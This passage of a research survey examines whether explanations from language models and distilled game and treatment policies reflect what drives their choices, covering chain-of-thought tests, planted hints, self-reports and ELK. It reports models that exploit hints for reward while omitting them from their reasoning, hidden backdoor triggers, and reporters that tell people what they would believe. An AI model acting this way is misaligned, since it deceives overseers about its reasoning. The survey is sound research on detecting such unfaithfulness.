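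This is good evidence that QUEEN doesn't simply copy Leela's choice, but it doesn't show that QUEEN's prose determines its move. Seven rounds of training on moves checked by Stockfish could have led QUEEN to favor different moves from Leela before it writes any analysis. Information lost between the two networks would also produce disagreement. The choice of positions affects the agreement rate too, because players of similar strength often differ when several moves are equally good. QUEEN agreed with Leela 46.2 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from picking at random among five moves, so Leela may still have considerable influence.

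The order of QUEEN's text gives reason to doubt that its comparison of moves led to its choice. A language model writes from left to right, so a sentence can't influence anything that comes before it. In the printed example, QUEEN describes the position in general terms, names queen to c2 as the best move, and only then discusses the two alternatives. That comparison can't have led to the initial choice, and at most could have changed the final "best move" field, if it had revealed a problem and QUEEN had switched to another move.

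The explanations QUEEN trained on described a real comparison, because the loop had evaluated three positions and chosen between them. But the loop based its choice on the numbers, and the trained model writes the same kind of text without evaluating the three positions separately. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found in Leela suggests the model could make a similar comparison in its activations, but the paper doesn't test this.

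Naming the move so early also makes QUEEN's reasons harder to test, since a reader can infer the choice without them. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, measured this effect in GPT-4.1-mini's explanations for 50 endgame puzzles. Qwen2.5-32B ranked GPT-4.1-mini's move first in 8 percent of the puzzles when given only the position, 50 percent when also given a brief explanation, and 12 percent when moves and squares were removed from that explanation. The difference between 8 and 12 percent is two puzzles, so nearly all the benefit came from naming the move. This test measures what an explanation conveys to another model, not what caused the original choice. The same masking could show whether QUEEN's reasons still point to its move after "queen to c2" is removed.

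## Does the explanation a trained model gives describe what drives its choice?

QUEEN names its move before it compares the alternatives. Other students explain first, and some systems leave the explanation to a second model. Each of these three arrangements has its own probability of producing an explanation r and an action a:

- The student explains and then chooses: p(r | s) p(a | s, r).
- The student chooses and then explains: p(a | s) p(r | s, a).
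- The student chooses and a separate model, q, explains: p(a | s) q(r | s, a).

An explanation can affect the action only if the student writes it before choosing, as C1 and the LeAct students do. A later explanation can still be true, as when a driver who has just braked truthfully says that she saw a child in the road. But the explainer needs some information about how the choice was made. A student that explains its own action can use the activations that produced it, while a separate explainer has only what its designers give it.

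### A separate explainer for sepsis treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, present R-LLMC, a system that recommends one of five dose levels for each treatment every four hours. That makes 25 possible actions. The group trained it on the records of 4,043 intensive-care patients. It works in four steps:

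1. A copy of the language model Qwen3-4B, trained by behaviour cloning on doctors' orders, reads the patient's measurements and gives each of the 25 actions a probability.
2. The system draws eight actions from these probabilities.
3. A numerical network called the *critic*, which learned from whether patients survived, scores the eight. The system takes the one with the highest score, but first sets aside any on which the critic's two estimates differ too much, unless that would leave none.
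4. A second copy of Qwen3-4B, trained separately, receives the chosen action and up to four recent sets of measurements, and writes a rationale.

The critic strongly influences the choice. Suppose the cloned model gives an action a probability of 20 percent and the critic ranks it first. The action is chosen if it appears at least once among the eight draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 percent. But the explainer never receives the critic's scores, so it cannot report that a high score determined the choice.

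Pei and colleagues write that they do not treat the rationale as "an account of the computation that produced the action", as evidence for the choice, or as a guarantee that the treatment is right. They claim that the text can't alter the treatment, and this follows from the design. They also hope that showing the rationale beside the measurements will help doctors notice problems. In one illustration, the system recommends another large dose of fluid for a patient who has stable blood pressure and has already received a lot, and a reviewer lowers the dose.

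The group checked 1,000 rationales against the patients' measurements. The rationales mentioned shock more often when lactate, a warning sign of poor circulation, was high, and kidney trouble more often when creatinine was high. This is good evidence that the rationales reflect the patient's condition. But the analysis held the action fixed and didn't examine whether a different dose would have produced different reasons, so it doesn't show that the rationales reflect the decision.

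The explainer's training texts also came from a language model, not from the doctors. That model had access to each patient's whole course, including the outcome, when it explained the doctors' orders. The group removed the outcomes and checked the statements against earlier measurements, but acknowledges that some hindsight may remain. The explainer therefore learned from guesses about doctors' reasons and applies them to choices that a critic has heavily influenced.

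Doctors would have good reason to want a faithful explanation, because the evidence for the recommendations is uncertain. Estimated outcomes for 500 test patients were better under the recommendations than under the doctors' policy. But the main estimate weighted those patients so unevenly that it carried about as much information as 1.9 patients would, and at a second hospital the difference could easily be due to chance.

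### Changing the text to see whether the answer changes

When a student writes its explanation before choosing an action, researchers can change the explanation and see whether the action also changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed several tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They ran the tests on a language model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains of thought averaged four sentences.

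In the simplest test, the researchers cut a chain of thought short after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the answer is the same with no text, the reasoning was probably post-hoc. They plotted how often the early answer matched the final one against the share of the text kept, and used the area above the curve as a score, which is higher when the answer depends more on the text. For example, if the answers match 40 percent of the time with no text, 60 percent with a third of it, 80 percent with two thirds and always with all of it, the score is 0.30.

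Another test inserts a mistake into the model's written reasoning. One question states that 30 percent of a population own a television and that 24 percent of those own at least four, and asks what share of everyone owns at least four. The right answer is 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model continued from there and calculated 6 percent. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67 percent, which was also wrong. Its answer therefore depended on the written reasoning.

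| Questions | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model relied on its text far more for algebra than for easy science questions, which it could answer without reasoning. On the logic questions, the text often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a text can influence a choice without making it better.

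Two further tests checked whether the chain helps for reasons other than its stated content. Replacing the chain with rows of dots didn't raise accuracy, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit. Paraphrasing the chain also made little difference. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) explains that if a paraphrase changes the answer, the model was relying on the wording rather than the content.

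Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the largest model. On addition problems, it changed answers less often when the sums were easier. Both results fit the idea that a model relies less on its written reasoning when it can answer without it. If this holds for students that learn from silent experts, their explanations could become less faithful as their play improves.

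More recent measurements also show that difficulty matters. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, started from questions that Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, had answered correctly. They put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time on the GSM8K maths problems, 22.3 percent on MMLU and 40.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Without interference, the model's accuracy was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 percent, respectively.

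These three figures reflect differences in the type of error as well as in difficulty, because only the maths problems had altered numbers or operations. The others had misleading remarks, such as a confident statement of a wrong answer. Jia and Mu therefore also tried misleading remarks on GSM8K, where 6.5 percent led to a wrong answer, and altered numbers on the hard collection's arithmetic task, where 64.5 percent did. They attribute almost all of the variation to difficulty. Difficulty does matter a lot, but so does the type of error, so their claim seems too strong. Misleading remarks on the same arithmetic task led to a wrong answer at most 24.2 percent of the time.

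When a model answers correctly after an error is inserted into its text, it may have ignored the text, or it may have read the error and corrected it. Jia and Mu tried to separate these cases using a language model as judge, but the share of right answers attributed to ignoring the error ranged from 4 to 89 percent depending on the judge's instructions. Only the split between right and wrong answers was stable.

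The same tests would work on a chess student. In the opening example, researchers could change "The rook guards f7" to "Nothing guards f7" and let the student continue. If it still took on f7 with the queen, that sentence probably didn't lead it to the move, unless the student had noticed the mistake. The changed sentence would have to come before the text names the move, since a student may simply copy a move it has already written. Similarly, Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginning of each chain because the end almost always stated the answer.

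Passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient for a chain of thought to be faithful. Passing shows that the text influences the answer, but the text could still omit other influences. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to find out how the model really reasoned.

### Planting a hint

To test for omissions, researchers can add an influence of their own and see whether the model's text mentions it. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding biases to the prompt, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers or an answer attributed to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and didn't mention it. Similarly, the shoppers in the stocking study didn't mention the position of the stockings.

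The models in those experiments had not been through the extensive reinforcement learning that produces today's reasoning models. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two models that had, using six types of hint, including a suggestion from the user and information supposedly obtained through unauthorised access to the answers. According to Young's summary, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. More reinforcement learning on correct answers raised these rates a little before they levelled off. When training led a model to exploit the hints for reward, it mentioned them in under 2 percent of cases.

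Young tested the same types of hint on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought in each of these cases acknowledged relying on the hint, and found that 69.7 percent did. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, with no clear relation to model size.

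A second method gave 82.6 percent. It counted any chain that matched certain keywords as acknowledging the hint, and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. The results of the two methods differed most for the suggestion from an expert.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You answered this before and chose B" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 53.9% | 97.3% |
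| A data tag gives the answer as B | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access shows that the answer is B | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap in the second row probably arises because a chain can mention the professor without presenting his opinion as a reason for the answer. The stricter count is more informative for someone who wants to know what drove a choice. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent on it, almost twice its rate in the 2025 study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a more generous judge may all have contributed. These rates therefore depend heavily on the test and aren't a fixed property of a model.

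Which text people read also matters. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, then a separate answer for the user, often with a short explanation. In a rougher count based only on keywords, Young found the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains and 28.6 percent of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its chains and none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which also covers 12 models with public weights, classified 55.4 percent of the cases where the hint influenced the answer as mentioning it only in the chain, and 11.8 percent as not mentioning it at all. A student trained to give users a tidy explanation could leave out the same things, so that explanation may be unfaithful even if the chain of thought is faithful.

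Some of the answers counted as influenced by a hint would have changed anyway. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes an experiment in which models got a problem wrong, received a hint towards the right answer, and then got it right without mentioning the hint. When the researchers asked again without the hint, the models solved 59 percent of these problems in one new attempt. In such cases, a chain of thought that omits the hint may be accurate. The problem is probably smaller in Young's experiment, where the hints pointed to a specific wrong option, but a single answer without the hint is still a weak baseline.

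### Does training on justifications teach a model to justify?

Many of the students described so far learned from rationales whose authors already knew the action. There is a good theoretical reason to worry about this. Suppose the expert chooses action a with probability π*(a | s), and a teacher who sees that action writes rationale r with probability q(r | s, a). A student that imitates the training texts perfectly then writes r with probability

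Σ π*(a | s) q(r | s, a),

where the sum runs over the possible actions. A student could achieve this by silently choosing an action as the expert would, writing the kind of rationale the teacher would write for it, and then stating the action. Another student could write the same texts but work out the action from them. Fine-tuning gives both students the same loss, so it doesn't favour the one that uses its reasons.

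Which of these a student learns probably depends on whether it can work out the expert's move in its activations, from the position alone, before it writes anything. If it can, the text doesn't help it choose. Otherwise it has to use the text, which fits the finding that models rely on their reasoning more when questions are hard. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other work with a similar conclusion, that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. It also cites evidence that models can keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

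The style of the teacher's rationales may matter too. A student can imitate a rationale that opens with "The queen sacrifice on f7 wins" only if it has already picked the move. If the rationale discusses several moves first, the student can decide later, as it writes. C1's feigned-discovery texts have this second form, but the student could still learn to pick the move silently and then imitate a search for it.

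The evidence for this worry is mostly indirect. In the maths experiment by Lee, Lee and colleagues, student models trained on solutions written with the answer in view stated an answer early more often. We would expect this from a student that has learned to justify answers, but an early answer could also be a guess that the student then checks. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which models trained on a larger model's outputs often retrieved an answer and made up reasoning to support it. That study addresses the question more directly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of showing the teacher the answer.

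Reinforcement learning may not correct the problem. The same paper cites a finding that rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without lowering accuracy. The 2025 study of reasoning models found that faithfulness improved modestly, but the two studies may not have measured the same thing. In chess, the student model that Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained on single best moves also began to play moves that its reasoning didn't support.

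A more direct experiment would train two students on the same positions and moves. One would learn from rationales written by a teacher that was shown the move, and the other from rationales written by a teacher that found the move unaided. Researchers could then cut short or alter both students' reasoning. If both students played equally well but the first student's moves changed less often, the likely cause would be that its teacher was shown the move.

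### Can a model describe a policy it learned from decisions alone?

A student might also be able to describe its policy without having seen any rationales. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of a behaviour that never described it. In one experiment, the models learned to choose riskier economic options. When the researchers asked about their attitude to risk, these models described themselves as risk-seeking, while models trained on cautious choices described themselves as cautious. The descriptions therefore depended on which choices the models had learned, not just on having been fine-tuned.

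These descriptions were accurate at a general level but could miss what triggered a behaviour. Betley and colleagues also trained models to behave unusually only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. The models could sometimes identify that they had a trigger, but they normally couldn't output it when asked directly. Similarly, a model trained on a clinician's decisions might report that it prescribes antibiotics readily but be unable to identify fever as the trigger.

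Plunkett and colleagues tested more detailed reports in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays according to randomly generated weights for their attributes. For example, if natural light has a weight of 3 and quiet a weight of 1, a flat that scores 8 for light and 3 for quiet gets 3 × 8 + 3 = 27 points. One that scores 5 and 9 gets 24, so the model should choose the first. If both weights were 1, it should choose the second, by 14 points to 11. The models learned from choices like these and then had to report how much weight they gave each attribute.

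The models' reports matched the trained weights well. Because the weights were random, a model couldn't get them right by guessing what people usually want from a flat. Further training on accurate reports made these reports more accurate, including for decisions whose weights the researchers had not trained into the models.

However, a model can give a correct report without observing its own workings. Fine-tuning on risky choices may strengthen a general association with boldness, which then affects both the model's choices and the words it uses about itself. The model in the flats experiment could imagine a few choices, notice which flats it prefers, and infer the weights, much as an outsider who saw its choices could. Nisbett and Wilson raised the same possibility about people. Random weights rule out guesses based on common sense, but they don't rule out either of these explanations.

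This objection matters less for faithfulness than it may seem. If a student's explanation gives light three times the weight of quiet, and its choices do too, the explanation is true however the student produced it. The method matters more when nobody can check the explanation. A model that infers its policy by predicting its own choices may be wrong about unusual situations, where it may choose differently from what it predicted.

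An explanation that is accurate about the student can also be wrong about the expert. If the clinician in the hospital example relies on white-cell count and the student learned to rely on fever, the student's explanation could describe its own rule accurately and still mislead anyone who took it as the clinician's.

Knowing one's general tendencies is also different from knowing why one made a particular choice, as Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?*. Their method has a language model look for unexpected behaviour by another model and then edit the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The input names, max and min, apparently caused the mistake, because it occurred only once in 30 attempts when they were changed to a and b.

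The group used thousands of such experiments to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The trained models did much better than before on new cases, including prompts from a different source and questions with planted hints. This breadth is encouraging because earlier gains have sometimes been narrow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints but by only 2 on more general questions. They do not claim that the trained models succeed by introspection.

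Predicting the effect of an edit someone else proposes is easier than naming the cause unprompted, and training models to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues gave a separate explainer, Claude Opus 4.8, three tools for interpreting the model's activations, but none improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that mattered and the behaviour it caused. But when the group examined one tool's descriptions, they found the causal link stated for only 0.6 percent of the edits that had changed the behaviour.

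## How can one test whether an explanation conveys the expert's policy?

Researchers often evaluate explanations by having people or a language model rate them, as Bhaskar and colleagues did with QUEEN's prose. Ratings are easy to collect and reveal many mistakes, but a rater who is weaker than the expert can often judge only whether an explanation seems right. A more informative test is whether the explanation helps readers predict the expert's actions or choose equally good ones themselves, as it should if it conveys the expert's policy.

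Plausibility ratings can be almost unrelated to how well an explanation helps readers predict the explainer's answers. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had people rate the plausibility of explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and measured how well readers could use each explanation to predict the same model's answers to related questions. The two measures correlated at about 0.02, although the raters' scores correlated with each other at about 0.38.

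In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to find a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. This explanation is sensible and factually correct, and a reader who relied on it would predict that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find there. But when asked, GPT-4 said that it is not hard to find.

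### Learning to say what people would believe

Training on ratings could make this problem worse. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system contains a network that predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. If the actions include tampering with the camera, the network may have to represent the tampering to predict the picture, even though the picture looks normal.

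To find out what the network has worked out, people train a *reporter*, which reads the network's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can only train it on cases that are simple enough for them to know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these cases:

- The *direct translator* puts what the network represents into human terms.
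- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and says that.

When someone tampers with the camera in a way that people can't detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people sometimes mislabel the training cases, training even favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces their mistakes.

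A student could read a chess network's activations and get a reward when Grandmasters accept its explanations of the network's moves. That student could likewise learn to say what a Grandmaster would say about a move, regardless of what the network computed.

This is an argument about what could go wrong, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. They also chose facts that people easily understand, such as whether a diamond is in a room. A chess network's reasons may be harder to translate.

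One reply is to make the system predict the future from the reporter's answers. *elk contest submission route understanding through the human*, a prize-winning proposal that Varma and Kumar co-wrote, takes this approach. A human simulator's answers leave out whatever people would miss, so they lead to worse predictions in situations that people don't fully understand. Training should therefore favour the direct translator.

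This idea is promising, but it assumes that human terms can express everything that matters for the prediction. The two parts of the system might also develop a private code in which "yes" and "no" lose their usual meanings. Rewarding answers just for being varied isn't enough, as the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out, because a reporter could use the network's activations as a random seed to choose among answers a person would consider possible.

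### Predicting the expert

Researchers use the term *simulatability* for how well a reader, who may be a person or a model, can predict a policy's actions. They can measure what an explanation adds by testing readers with and without it:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

The result depends on whether readers predict the action that the text explains or actions in new states. Suppose the clinician in the hospital log treats exactly the patients with a fever. Readers learn that one patient has a fever, a high white-cell count and a cough, and 60 percent of them correctly predict that she treated him. Each reader then gets one of three texts, all of which reveal that she ordered treatment, so accuracy rises to 100 percent for every text.

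Next, readers predict her orders for the four kinds of patient missing from the log, who have either a fever or a high white-cell count but not both. Readers who know only that she treated the first patient might expect her to treat all four, which is right for two. Readers predict all four orders correctly if they believe the fever explanation and none if they believe the white-cell explanation.

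| Text | Gain for the explained patient | Gain for new patients |
|---|---|---|
| "She treated him." | +40 points | 0 |
| "She treated him because of his fever." | +40 points | +50 points |
| "She treated him because of his white-cell count." | +40 points | −50 points |

A text that only names the action therefore passes the first test and fails the second, as does a false reason that happens to fit the explained patient. LeAct's prediction score is a version of the first test, so it needs other defences against texts that reveal the answer.

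### Correcting for explanations that give the answer away

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, kept the first test but tried to correct for this problem. They count an explanation as *leaking* if a reader can predict the model's answer from the explanation alone. They then calculate the average gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and average the two results.

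Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and have an average gain of 20 points, while the other 10 mislead readers and have an average gain of −10. The ordinary average is 17 points, but the adjusted score is 5.

Hase and colleagues used T5, a small language model, as the reader. One model chose answers to CommonsenseQA questions and then explained them. From these explanations, the reader predicted 92.3 percent of the model's answers. It predicted 90.1 percent of people's answers from their own explanations. But the adjusted score was 14.7 points for people's explanations and −1.3 for the model's, which is indistinguishable from zero. The model's explanations had helped mostly by revealing the answer.

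Crowdworkers' ratings didn't reflect this difference. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer, and the adjusted score correlated poorly with the ratings. This is another reason to be careful about training on human approval. Hase and colleagues also tried training models to write explanations that helped the reader without giving away the answer. With the more stable of their two training methods, only one of four changes in the adjusted score was statistically significant.

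The correction has a weakness when nearly all explanations leak. The group estimated that 97 percent of people's explanations leaked on a second dataset, so the remaining 3 percent determined half of the score. Leaking isn't necessarily a fault, since a good reason often makes the conclusion obvious.

### Predicting answers to new questions

Chen and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by testing readers on new questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Their method has three steps:

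1. Language models write new questions that the explanation seems to bear on.
2. A reader infers from the explanation how the model would answer each one, or marks it as impossible to infer.
3. The model answers the questions, and the method calculates the share of the reader's inferences that were right. Chen and colleagues call this *precision*.

If a reader can infer answers to six of ten questions and five of those answers are right, precision is 83 percent. A second measure, *generality*, is higher when the questions a reader can answer are more varied. For example, the explanation "Humans do not consume meat" would apply to more questions than "Muslims do not consume pork".

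Precision was about 80 percent on yes-or-no questions that required several facts. Whether the model explained before or after answering made little difference, which is somewhat surprising because only an explanation written first can influence the answer. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well readers would have predicted the answers without an explanation, so we can't tell how much of the 80 percent came from the explanations.

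Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, included that comparison. They had 18 language models make predictions about cases from real datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each prediction. Five other models then predicted the answer for a real case that differed in at most two features. The group divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

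normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80 to 84 percent, the gain is 4 points and the normalised gain is 20 percent, since 20 points of improvement were possible. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with normalised gains of 11 to 37 percent. But in roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases, all five readers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation.

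One such case was a moral dilemma in which continuing straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations helped readers more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. They attribute this to self-knowledge. If they are right, explanations of silent experts would lack this advantage, because an explanation of Stockfish must come from something other than Stockfish.

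How much an explanation improves a reader's predictions also depends on the reader. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points but a stronger model's by only about 15, because the stronger model could already predict more of the answers. People's predictions also improved.

An explanation can also help readers by teaching them about the task. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave a reader one model's reasoning about a passage and asked it to predict answers to another question about the same passage. Reasoning by a Llama model improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore didn't depend on whose answers the reader was predicting.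 In chess, a sound analysis might help a reader predict the moves of Stockfish, Leela and a Grandmaster without conveying anything particular about any of them.

A new question doesn't completely prevent leaks either. In one of that study's examples, the reasoning states that the passage doesn't mention the Office of Eastern Medicine, and the reader then has to predict the model's answer to a question about when that office was founded.

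More fluent wording helped little. Quoting, in a fixed template, the sentence that most influenced the model's answer gave an average gain of 13.8 points. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote such evidence in more natural prose, the average gain was about 2 points.

Matching exact answers is too strict for some tasks. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that no explanation of how a model summarises news would let a reader predict the exact wording of its next summary. The problem is milder in chess, where two moves can be equally good. One solution is to have the reader play on and then score the resulting position.

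### Following a strategy against several replies

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) test descriptions this way in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*. They want a description to tell a player what to do now and how to respond to the opponent's replies, so that the player can recover the engine's policy for a whole puzzle.

The method begins with a tree of moves from Stockfish. In each position, the tree keeps only Stockfish's best move for the player solving the puzzle and the three best replies for the opponent. An opponent typically has about 35 legal moves, so limiting the replies to three reduces a puzzle with two opponent turns from about 1,225 lines of play (35 × 35) to nine (3 × 3).

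A language model, either o3 or gpt-oss-120b, then turned the tree into a short description. For comparison, the group had the models write descriptions from concepts, such as "fork", that Lichess users had attached to the puzzle. In some versions, the model criticised and revised its description for up to three rounds.

To test a description, another player reads it and plays the puzzle:

1. The player makes a move.
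2. Stockfish supplies the opponent's three best replies.
3. The player responds to each one, and Stockfish scores the resulting positions.
4. Play continues from the position with the worst score for the player, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the puzzle ends.

In the opening example, a description might give queen takes f7 and then, if the king goes to h8, queen takes g7 mate. The test would also include king to h7. The same capture is mate there too, but the player has to find it without help.

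The final score converts Stockfish's evaluation into a chance of winning:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns)).

An equal position scores 0.50, and an advantage of three pawns scores about 0.75. The table gives average scores on 100 puzzles when o3 wrote the descriptions.

| What the player received | o3 as player | gpt-oss-120b as player |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| List of concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
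| Description based on concepts | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| Description based on the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The same, after revision | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| The tree itself, as data | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Stockfish's moves throughout | 0.877 | 0.877 |

For o3, a description based on the tree closed three quarters of the gap between its unaided score and Stockfish's. That gain is large compared with the variation between runs (standard deviation about 0.04). The gain from 0.622 to 0.648 with concepts could easily be chance. A word like "fork" may be a useful hint, but it doesn't specify which piece to move or what to do next.

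### Thirty students

Cui and colleagues also tested descriptions on 30 university students, using 30 puzzles from a children's chess book. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's solution and ten with a description that o3 had written from the tree. The group scored the games against the three best replies and, separately, against the best reply alone, which gives the main line.

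| Students' average score | Three replies | Main line only |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 0.437 | 0.452 |
| Written by a person | 0.531 | 0.573 |
| Written by o3 | 0.513 | 0.604 |
| Best possible | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Human-written texts and o3's both helped. The human-written texts helped more when the opponent had several replies, and o3's helped more on the main line. When o3 was the player, its own descriptions helped more than the book's under both conditions. The researchers suggest that people and language models may benefit from different kinds of description.

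This is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it. With three replies, the two texts differ by only 0.018 for students, while the standard deviation of the scores is about 0.125. The paper reports no significance test. The difference of 0.031 on the main line could also be chance.

The texts did differ in style. For one puzzle, the book explains in one sentence that White gives up the queen and wins it back with a knight fork. o3's version lists a response to each of three replies and mistakenly calls a black knight a pawn. A longer text covers more cases but gives the reader more to follow and more chances to be misled.

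### What the score depends on

A player's score depends on the player's own skill as well as on the description, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. In an experiment with xiangqi, or Chinese chess, o3 scored 0.083 unaided and 0.453 when given the tree as data, while the engine scored 0.651. The tree lists the engine's moves, so a player who followed it should have come close to the engine's score. The researchers suggest that o3 used the tree as a hint and still chose moves itself.

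The score also depends on the writer's own knowledge. With gpt-oss-120b as the player, a list of concepts scored 0.320 and o3's description of the same concepts scored 0.475. Part of the improvement came from moves that o3 worked out itself and added. In such cases, the score measures both o3's chess skill and how well it conveys what it was given.

The test also covers fewer new states than it may seem to, because the tree and the test both use Stockfish's three best replies for the opponent. As long as the player follows the engine's moves, these should mostly be the same replies. A high score therefore shows that the description preserved the contents of the tree, but it is weak evidence that a reader could handle a reply the writer had never seen. Leaving one good reply out of the writer's tree and including it in the test would help measure that ability.

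Finally, a description can score well without giving any reasons. The tree contains only moves, yet giving it to o3 produced one of the two highest scores. Cui and colleagues call a description faithful if it preserves the engine's strategy, which is a reasonable standard for teaching people to play. But meeting that standard doesn't show whether a sentence about king safety describes why Stockfish preferred a move. As with LeAct's score, two explanations that predict the same actions in every tested state also get the same score. The tests in the previous section, which alter a model's written reasoning, instead address what caused the action.

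### Explanations of wrong advice

An explanation can improve a person's decisions on average and still make bad advice more convincing. Suppose a system advises doctors on 100 patients, with two possible treatments for each, and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, doctors follow 64 of the 80 correct recommendations and reject 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so they choose the right treatment for 76 patients. With explanations, they follow 76 of the correct recommendations but reject only 6 of the wrong ones, so they choose the right treatment for 82. Their overall accuracy doesn't show that they now accept 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of 8, a problem researchers call *over-reliance*.

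Chen and colleagues found some evidence that explanations can lead people to wrong conclusions. In one check, they made a model argue for the answer it had rejected. Readers then predicted the model's other answers correctly only 38.2 percent of the time, compared with 83.4 percent for ordinary explanations. This shows that a misleading explanation can give people a false picture of a model. It doesn't show that people would accept the model's advice, because the study told readers to infer what the explanation implied.

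In Cui and colleagues' experiments, bad descriptions made a capable player worse. o3 scored 0.611 when given only the list of concepts, 0.519 when given descriptions that gpt-oss-120b wrote from the concepts alone, and 0.421 after gpt-oss-120b revised those descriptions. In one puzzle where Black's only legal capture was with the king, gpt-oss-120b recommended capturing with the queen. However, the prompt told o3 that the description came from a chess expert and that o3 should try to follow it, so the scores partly measure o3's obedience.

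The same study's results for students are weaker evidence about over-reliance, because the students' texts were based on Stockfish's moves or a book's solutions and so mostly recommended good moves. A direct test could use the same puzzles but recommend a bad move in some of them, showing some students only the recommended move and others the move with reasons. If the students who saw reasons played more of the bad moves, the reasons would have made them less able to catch the expert's errors.
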